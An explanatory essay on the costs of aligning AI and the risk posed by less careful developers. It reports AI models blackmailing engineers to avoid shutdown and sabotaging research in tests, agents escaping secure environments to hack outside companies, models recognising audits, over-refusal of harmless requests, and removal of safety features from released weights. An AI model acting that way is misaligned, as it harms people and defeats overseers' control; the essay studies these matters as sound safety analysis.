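# What follows if only careful AI developers can align their systems

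## What does it mean for only careful developers to be able to align AI?

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could do something else without being caught or stopped. Researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably. Suppose some of them learn how, but the method requires rare skill, a lot of computing power, or spending that a company in a hurry would rather avoid. Some developers would then build powerful AI that does what people want, others would build powerful AI that doesn't, and both kinds would affect everyone.

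### How developers build frontier AI, and how it goes wrong

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest existing capability. There are few of them, largely because building such systems is expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and reports that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A large part of the computing goes into pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train a model on vast amounts of text, images and sound. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs it likes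 and penalising those it doesn't.

No programmer writes an AI system's behaviour line by line, and no one can yet confidently read a system's goals from its weights. A system may therefore learn a different goal from the one its developer intended. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback learned to persuade the people judging their answers, although the answers themselves became no more accurate. In other cases the reward is fine, but the system still learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score.

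A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system that helps a fraudster on request is a different problem, because it obeys and the harm comes from the user. Misalignment is harmless in a coin-collecting agent, but developers now let AI agents write software and operate computers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

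### The alignment tax

LessWrong, a discussion forum with a reference wiki on AI safety, defines the alignment tax as what developers must spend or give up to ensure that a system is aligned, beyond what an unaligned alternative would require. This may include time, computing and product quality as well as money. If the tax were zero, developers would have no reason to skip alignment. If aligning a system made it useless, they would have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

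A safety proposal can fail simply because its tax is too high. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of a rule to build only AI of the kind that existed in 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but they are worth so much less than newer ones that many developers would ignore the rule.

Companies have commercial reasons to do some alignment work, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe. For example, training a model towards answers that human raters prefer makes it more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Dung and Mai contrast this with more demanding approaches, such as building a system that explains and predicts but does not act on goals of its own. They judge that these approaches share fewer weaknesses with the commercially useful methods, but that private frontier laboratories are unlikely to fund them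 for fear of falling behind. A hurried developer would therefore mostly leave out work that its customers would not notice.

That makes the omission hard to spot from outside. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that today's systems already strike a reasonable balance of what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks such systems could still carry a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe because of what they do on the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagrees in the same discussion, expecting most of the danger to come from systems that consistently have large unintended goals. On either view, months of good behaviour in ordinary use are weak evidence that a developer has done the resource-intensive part of alignment.

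### Cannot and will not

A careful developer has the means to align its systems and accepts the tradeoffs involved. Other developers could lack the expertise, if only a few dozen or a few hundred people can make the methods work and all of them work elsewhere. They could also lack safety compute, which is computing power used for alignment research, testing and monitoring instead of for making the system more capable or serving customers. Or they could have both the expertise and the computing power but be unwilling to accept the tradeoffs.

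Dung and Mai list "low willingness or capability to pay a safety tax" as a single way for safety techniques to fail, but unwillingness and inability call for different remedies. A developer that cannot align its system needs help, such as published methods, access to experts, subsidised computing or more time. Giving that help is complicated because knowledge of how to make AI safer can often also be used to make it more capable. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which might improve oversight but also enable riskier applications.

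A free manual won't help if a developer is unwilling to align its system. The developer's incentives have to change, for example through legal liability or a rule that binds every frontier developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a company that slows down for safety and bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. A company in that position might welcome a rule that also held back its rivals, but a company that doesn't believe in the danger would have to be made to comply.

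Reducing the alignment tax helps with both kinds of shortfall. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose analysis LessWrong summarises, distinguishes between finding the will to accept the tax and making it small enough that developers accept it without much persuading.

In practice, a developer that cannot align its system can be hard to distinguish from one that will not, especially when the shortage is of computing power. A company that has committed all its chips to training and customers can truthfully say it has none to spare for safety, even though it chose to commit them. Another developer may wrongly believe it has aligned its system. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course provider, lists such misjudgment among the reasons an organisation might deploy a dangerous system. Subsidies and penalties have little effect on that developer unless somebody can show it the mistake.

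### Racing through a minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) compares the developers of powerful AI to people racing across mined ground. Each wants to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger them all. A cautious racer can't escape the danger by going slowly, because someone less cautious may then take the lead. The essay assumes that transformative AI could come soon, that such systems run a significant risk of acquiring dangerous aims, and that it will be hard to tell which systems have them.

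Holden Karnofsky then supposes that alignment turns out to be relatively easy, so that a project can make safe, powerful systems with about 10% more effort than dangerous, powerful ones. This figure is an assumption rather than a measurement. The situation still looks "pretty nerve-wracking" to him, because so many different players could try to build systems without putting in that extra effort. Disputes over AI risk are usually about how hard alignment is, but here the danger comes from how many separate organisations have to do it. AI Safety Fundamentals reaches a similar conclusion and notes that it did so without assuming that alignment is an extraordinarily difficult technical problem.

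A small alignment tax also affects some developers more than others. A developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer. On a two-year project, 10% more work adds about ten weeks. A developer six months ahead can spend ten weeks on alignment and still finish first. One that is level with three rivals would drop to fourth if the others skipped the work. A laggard is a developer that builds powerful AI later than the leader and does not, or cannot, align it. Being late makes the ten weeks harder to give up, but it does not by itself make a developer a laggard.

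### One careless developer in ten

Many collective efforts depend on the total contribution, so a few shirkers do little damage. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some public goods the community instead gets only the largest single contribution (a best-shot rule) or the smallest (a weakest-link rule). For example, if each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall, water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

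Blomquist and colleagues apply both rules to AI safety. Discovering a safety technique can be a best-shot problem, since one breakthrough could serve everybody. Using it everywhere is closer to a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in any one place could create risk for all, much as a disease that emerges in one country spreads to others. So researchers could solve alignment and the world could still face a risk whose size depends almost entirely on the least careful developer.

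The chance that at least one developer skips alignment rises quickly with the number of developers. If ten developers decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of skipping alignment, the chance that all ten do the work is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one skips it is therefore about 65%.

The chance that at least one developer skips, for other numbers:

| Each developer's chance of skipping | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
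|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The weakest assumption here is that developers choose independently. They watch one another, hire from the same pool and answer to similar investors. If their choices were perfectly correlated, so that either all ten skipped or none did, the chance of at least one skipping would fall from 65% to 10%. A middle case is more realistic. For example, there might be a one-in-four chance of a frantic race in which each developer skips with probability 34%, and otherwise each skips with probability 2%. The average would still be 10% per developer, but the chance of at least one skipping would be about 38%.

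The lower figure is only partly reassuring. Correlation makes it less likely that any developer skips, but if one does, others probably will too, which leaves fewer careful developers to deal with the consequences. Dung and Mai do a similar calculation for safeguards, where correlation raises the risk. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together about once in ten billion cases, but if their failures are perfectly correlated, they will all fail together 10% of the time. Careful developers who all rely on the same few techniques may also share a blind spot.

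### When a laggard matters

Skipping alignment is not yet a catastrophe. If only four of the ten developers can build anything capable of serious harm, the relevant chance is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, and if every developer that skips is too weak to do damage, it is zero. The worry needs two conditions: a laggard's system must become powerful enough to matter, and others must be unable to contain it. Put illustrative numbers on both. Suppose half of the systems built without alignment become powerful enough, and others fail to contain one in five of those. Each developer then contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, and the chance of at least one uncontained system among ten developers is about 10% instead of 65%. (This treats the failures of containment as independent too, which they might well not be.)

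Laggards can eventually reach a dangerous level of capability even if they remain well behind the leader. AI Safety Fundamentals gives an early example of how short a lead can be. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size, and within roughly another half-year about six developers had done so. Some researchers, however, rated the Chinese models well below GPT-3 in performance.

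Opinions differ most on whether misaligned systems could be contained. AI Safety Fundamentals cites researchers who think that a single organisation deploying a highly capable misaligned system could be enough to disempower humanity permanently. In his essay, Karnofsky's hope depends on cautious developers together having the power to stop incautious ones, or to stop their systems from causing a catastrophe, partly with the help of aligned AI. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#226*, he argued that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones. If he is right, the world could survive a few careless developers deploying misaligned systems.

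His answer gives a careful majority something to do, and it raises the question of whether a careful developer's lead is worth protecting. A lead lets a developer take on the alignment tax without losing its place, and it might allow time to prepare defences before laggards catch up. Karnofsky also argued in the interview that if Anthropic stopped, most of its competitors would be delighted and carry on. He is not disinterested, since he had joined Anthropic that year and has a large financial stake in it through his wife, one of its founders.

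The case for protection assumes that the leading developer can align its own systems. Novara Media (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’*, reports that at least 24 sources told the news site Axios that researchers at the two companies cannot control their most advanced models. The case also assumes that outsiders can tell who is careful. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking that has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the effort. Any developer in the race can believe that its own system would be less dangerous than a rival's, and AI Safety Fundamentals lists that belief among the reasons developers cut corners.

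Protecting a lead also means helping one organisation hold power that others may later be unable to check. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead called in September 2026 for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier. Whether to protect one developer's lead or slow everyone together depends on how likely trailing developers are to skip alignment, how much harm their systems could do, and how far others can trust the leading developer.

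## What does alignment cost?

Alignment may require a developer to spend more on research, on training each model or on running each query, and it may also weaken the product or take extra time. Karnofsky assumed a single figure of 10%, but the kind of burden matters as much as the total, because a laggard can avoid some of these burdens by copying what others have done.

### Five parts of the alignment tax

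One-off research is the work of finding an alignment method. Training cost recurs with every new model, because the developer has to apply the method, test the result and perhaps start again. Running cost recurs with every query, for example when a second AI system checks what the first one writes. Lost performance means the aligned system does its job less well or refuses work it should accept. Delay is time in which the developer could have been selling a product or training the next model.

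| Part of the tax | Does copying make it cheaper for a laggard? | Does scale make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off research | Yes, greatly, if the leader publishes its methods | Yes: a large developer spreads the cost over more models and customers |
| Training each model | Partly: the recipe may be free, but the laggard must run it and test the result | Yes, per query, because one model serves every customer |
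| Running each query | Partly: cheaper designs can spread, but each query still uses computing | Hardly: the bill grows with use |
| Lost performance | Yes, if a better training method is public | No: every customer gets the weaker system |
| Delay | Partly: copying avoids dead ends, but a new system still needs testing | A little: more chips and staff shorten some tests |

Copying helps most with research, although a publication may not include the know-how needed to use it. Scale mostly helps the developer with the most customers, which is rarely the one that is behind. If a method costs $100 million to find, a developer that serves ten billion queries pays one cent per query for it, while one that serves 100 million pays a dollar.

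Training costs are harder to avoid. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that developers mostly retrain larger models, so any capability lost in correcting a small model does not carry over to a bigger one. Presumably the benefit doesn't fully carry over either, so the developer has to redo much of the work. A laggard could skip this work by copying a finished model whose weights the leader had released, but it could then also undo the leader's corrections. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a finding that anyone with a language model's weights can remove most of its safety features for hundreds of dollars, on consumer-grade computers.

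Christiano describes two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it. One group can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align, and everybody may benefit. But each developer has to make its own decision to pay, and has to make it again for each model.

### Reasoning ability lost in safety training

Researchers have measured lost performance more often than any other cost of alignment, mainly in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They test a model on mathematics, science or coding problems, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test it again. They call the fall in its score the "safety tax", and count it as zero if the score rises.

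The tax is close to zero in the newest of these studies, *SAVeR²*, in which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Across five tests, the average score of a model with 14 billion weights rose from 73.35 to 73.84, and that of a model with 7 billion fell from 65.50 to 64.82. The largest model, with 671 billion weights, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on a test of general knowledge. The tax depends a good deal on the method, since the 14-billion model's average dropped to 68.70 when they trained it on an older safety dataset instead.

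Sun and colleagues' main technique is to remove the part of a safety training step that would set reasoning back. Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction. They calculate the step that would improve safety (s) and the step that would improve reasoning (r). If the two conflict, meaning the dot product s·r is negative, they replace s with s − (s·r / r·r) r. For example, if reasoning improves eastwards and the safety step points north-west, the model moves north. This works exactly only for very small steps, and the upper bound on the remaining loss in reasoning grows with the square of the step size.

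I don't think the result proves that the tax has gone, and neither number is very precise. The 14-billion model's half-point gain is smaller than the effect of one more correct answer on the 30-question mathematics test, one of the five tests. The 7-billion model that kept its reasoning scores also became less useful in another way. After the training, it refused 48% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 5%. Adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22%.

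Earlier studies found much larger losses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. Standard training on three safety datasets cut this average to 40.7, 21.1 and 18.5. They suspected that the examples caused the losses because other models had written them in a style different from the model's own. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the averages after training were 44.1, 42.3 and 48.7, with nearly the same level of safety.

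*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which gave this loss its name, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. Training on short, blunt refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut the average reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5. With longer, reasoned refusals, the average fell only to 56.3, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful. The training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the computing cost was trivial and the real drawback was the lost reasoning ability.

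These results fit what broader reviews have found. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* says that the capability lost to alignment is partly recoverable and that alignment sometimes improves capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence does not justify assuming a loss is unavoidable. A developer that is behind but can read the latest papers should be able to train a model to refuse with little loss of capability.

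Refusal, however, is mostly protection against misuse. It counts as alignment in a broad sense because developers intend it, but a model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still pursue goals of its own. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to bring out effective refusals, which suggests that the training mainly activates something the model had already learned. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a related hypothesis, that some safety training changes a model's visible responses more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. The evidence comes from selected models, but if the hypothesis holds more widely, refusal takes little training partly because it changes so little in the model.

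### The cost of watching a model while it runs

Monitoring can catch a system that acts on the wrong goals, though it doesn't give the system the right ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run models rather than train them). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the model's reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

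The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, which includes training and testing its more capable models with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this work uses, and does not pass the cost on to customers. If the share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

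Safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, are the best example of a safety measure whose computing overhead has fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an intermediate design cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. The latest version adds about 1%, because a small probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month of use, this version refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

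Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says made the system less practical to deploy. That overhead fell to about 1% in a year, and the general design is public, though a laggard would still have to build a probe for its own model. The classifiers also protect against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, among other things, so their overhead is weak evidence about the cost of alignment.

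Monitoring works much better when the model's written reasoning is readable, but keeping it readable involves trade-offs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models whose pre-training compute varied about a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing per answer and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, tested the models on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra waiting time, so the size of this tax in ordinary use is unclear.

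Developers may also have to give up some training methods. OpenAI aims to avoid training strongly on a model's reasoning, since the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training with longer context can limit improvements in readability even when it raises performance. A developer that cares only about performance would choose the longer context.

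### Delay

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller models and strengthened its safeguards. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access only after building new tests and monitoring. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, around the time of the August pause, considered its own safeguards good enough that it did not need to slow down.

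Such interruptions could become routine. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on aligning early human-level systems without fully understanding them, proposes auditing each model with many independent methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Each retry may mean discarding much of an expensive training run.

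The number of retries matters more than how long each one takes. Suppose an attempt takes four weeks, including the audit. If half of all attempts succeed, the developer needs two on average, or eight weeks. If one in five succeeds, it needs five, or 20 weeks. That would use up most of a six-month lead, and a laggard has no lead at all. Repeated attempts also make the audits less trustworthy, because a model that finally passes may have become better at passing audits rather than better aligned. The essay proposes using many different kinds of audit, which would take even more time.

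### How much computing do developers give to safety?

OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or causing its extinction. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that OpenAI never kept the pledge and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

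The size of OpenAI's shortfall depends on what it had promised. Quartz relates that, according to one of Fortune's sources, the company never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. The team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was due on the first reading, and between a fifth and two-fifths on the second.

The newer figure of 20% for monitoring can't be compared directly with the old pledge, though the two look similar. The pledge covered a share of the company's total computing and was meant for research, while the monitoring figure is a share of the work being monitored. OpenAI says its monitoring already takes this much, which makes the figure more informative than a promise, though OpenAI is the only source for it.

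### How the tax may change with capability

All these measurements come from systems much weaker than the ones people worry about most. The required tax is how much developers must invest in safety, relative to capability, to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe low. One tentative argument, with little data behind it, is that this tax will rise as AI improves and then fall.

The argument goes that the alignment tax is fairly low for systems about as smart as people, because such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret, and its developer would be watching for attempts to do so. The tax may be low again for AI vastly more capable than people, because by then researchers, many of them AI systems, would have had time to find designs that are safe by construction and need little supervision. The tax probably peaks in between,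 at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than the best humans but methods of aligning them are still immature.

Automated research could raise that peak. AI may learn to do capability research sooner than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. For example, it is simpler to test whether a model writes better code than whether it can be trusted. If AI automates safety research first, the peak should be lower by the same reasoning.

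I find the middle of this argument more convincing than its two ends. The early stage depends on developers watching their systems closely, which they have not always done. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the late stage, critics doubt that a very capable system will automatically be good at the philosophical judgement that some safety work seems to need. *Putting up Bumpers* gives some support to the rise in the middle, since it expects existing methods to become less reliable once systems reason much better than people.

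A laggard that reaches the peak years after the leader may be able to use mature methods that the leader has worked out and shared. If it is only three months behind, it faces nearly the full alignment tax when skipping that tax is most dangerous.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues explain why a laggard that accepts half the alignment tax can be less than half as good as one that accepts all of it. A developer gets much of the benefit from releasing a system but bears only part of the harm if something goes badly wrong. So there is a range of risk, which they call the dangerous valley, in which release is worthwhile for the developer but not for society.

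Suppose, for example, that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion, which is everything it has. A selfish developer would release the system if the chance of catastrophe were below 20%. Suppose also that society as a whole would gain $100 billion from the system but lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe, so it should want the system released only if the chance were below 1%. If the risk is 30%, the developer doesn't release the system, and nobody else is harmed. If some alignment work reduces the risk to 10%, the developer releases it, and society faces an expected loss of $1 trillion for a gain of $100 billion.

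The example assumes that the developer knows the risk and would hold back a system that threatened its own survival. A developer that underestimates the risk can enter the valley without noticing. A very reckless developer would have released the system even at 30% risk, so reducing the risk to 10% is a clear improvement. Partial alignment is therefore most likely to backfire with developers that are selfish but reasonably prudent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help laggards with cheap safety methods, because the help may persuade a developer to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

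### Which costs a laggard would skip

A laggard probably wouldn't skip refusal training or simple classifiers, because they now cost little, others have published much of the method, and customers and journalists quickly notice when a model lacks them. But it has little reason to do original alignment research if it can wait for someone else's results.

Delay is the part of alignment that developers would be most tempted to avoid. Copying other developers' work can't remove it, and developers under competitive pressure have the least time to spare. To save time, they would run fewer audits and patch a worrying result instead of retraining.

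A laggard would probably cut monitoring of internal work next, because its cost grows with use and outsiders don't see whether it happens. It might also give up readable reasoning if a less readable model scores higher. Still, it has some selfish reason to keep a basic version of both, since a misaligned agent inside the company could sabotage its research or use its chips for something else. The amount of monitoring would then depend on how seriously the company takes that danger to itself, without regard to the harm to everyone else.

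## Why is alignment expertise concentrated in a few developers?

A laggard that decided to do all of this work would still need people who know how to do it. These people are scarce, though many of them work outside the frontier developers. The experience that is hardest to get outside those developers comes from training frontier models, which few organisations do.

### How many people work on alignment?

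McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. He listed 70 organisations and made an intuitive guess at the headcount of each after looking at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He put Anthropic at 40 people, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15, a combined 85 of the 604, or about one in seven.

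The total is probably too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field, which would put the true number at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in method, but agreed that his approach could miss staff who work on safety only part of the time.

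In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found far more safety staff at the developers than McAleese did. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives the figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with McAleese's 15 six months earlier. Most of that gap must come from differing definitions, since Olson's tally comes without a definition of a safety role and may include policy staff. Replacing McAleese's 85 with her 373 would raise the developers' share of the field from 14% to about 42%.

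Alignment is only one part of safety. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. A reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work of any kind, including those who study today's models.

Published safety papers come from a wider range of organisations still. At the three main machine-learning conferences, the share of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers from those years, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51, so about nine in ten had no author from any of the three. These counts understate the companies' safety work, because much safety research appears on websites and in reports, and some is never published.

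### How Anthropic fixed one fault

Academics can study alignment, but they rarely train the most capable systems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of notable AI models came from industry in 2024. Developers learn things from training these models that a paper only partly conveys, as with Anthropic's work on blackmail.

In tests with fictional scenarios, models of the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in the safety training, rather than to safety training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour or training for other skills that encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools.

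The researchers tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in scenarios like the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

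They then tried examples quite unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment there. A developer with only the blackmail test would have thought both models equally well fixed.

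Some of the details would have been hard to guess. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it and answered it. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have) in view. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, while skipping the revision of the dilemma made almost no difference. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of the data was one of the most important parts of the work.

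One argument is that alignment depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and never fully write down. Readers of a paper on an alignment method learn which variant worked best, but the team that developed the method also learned what a promising failure looks like, which tests to distrust, and when a result is good enough to risk on an expensive training run.

### What could an outsider reproduce?

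An outsider could reproduce much of the work. The paper lists the steps for making the advice dataset and prints many of the instructions used in the experiments. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is free for anyone to use for any purpose, and Anthropic also gives away Petri, a tool for automated audits. Money is hardly an obstacle. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so 3 million tokens would cost $45, and even many rounds of drafts would be cheap.

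Getting the same result is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details may matter, and that another developer's base model may respond differently. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. So the outsider would have to check the rest of its training itself.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes how OpenAI trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs, taken from another study. The choice of documents made no substantial difference in realistic chat and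 agent tests. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so this wasn't a replication of Anthropic's experiment. But it shows that a rich and experienced developer can try the general idea without getting a substantial benefit.

Anthropic cannot rely on its own methods either. Seven months after Kutasov's paper, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized and others didn't. A lagging developer that copied the successful methods would still have to find out whether they generalize in its own model.

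Checking whether a model is aligned takes skill as well as tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score didn't show that Anthropic had solved alignment. Anthropic's interpretability researchers investigated this by looking at the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't do when a model's weights are secret. A developer that is behind on alignment could do the same with its own model, but only if it employed people who knew what to look for and were suspicious of a perfect score.

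### What spreads expertise, and what holds it back

Researchers take their expertise with them when they change jobs. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*. Fortune (2025) reports that he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety when he left. A move like his takes knowledge from one frontier developer to another and does little for developers that are behind, especially if researchers who care about safety prefer employers that already take it seriously. Competition also makes staff expensive to hire, and Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months.

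Fellowship programmes in AI safety expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of researchers McAleese counted. Most of these graduates are junior, however. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known programmes, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and the interviews pointed to a shortage of experienced researchers who can work independently and supervise others. Some senior people are also setting up organisations outside the companies. Import AI (2026) reports that Sequent, a new alignment organisation, wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hopes to raise $100–150 million initially.

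A lagging developer could also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This can transfer good behaviour along with ability, but the Sonnet 4 experiments suggest a limit, because examples of good behaviour did little until they included the reasons for it. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes how the company also restricts its models' help with AI research. It deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research abilities, such as improving the architecture of language models. It had planned to reduce the quality of such help from the earlier Fable 5 without telling the user, but dropped the plan after criticism. These limits are aimed at capability research, but they could also affect alignment researchers, who train models too.

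Much of what developers learn stays private. A commenter on *PSA* said that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about supervising AI but don't publish it. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe AI, is an extreme case. It had raised $3 billion and published little beyond a 217-word manifesto, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, a contractor's notes from a headcount for MATS in spring 2026. American export rules also limit the advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, so they can run fewer of the repeated experiments that build judgement.

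### Lack of skill or lack of effort?

In 2025, the developers with the most alignment expertise did not have the best-behaved models, at least on blackmail, which suggests that expertise was not the main difference between developers. Anthropic's original study of the problem put 16 models from several developers into the same fictional company, where each could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Yet *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* found that DeepSeek and xAI had essentially no safety teams.

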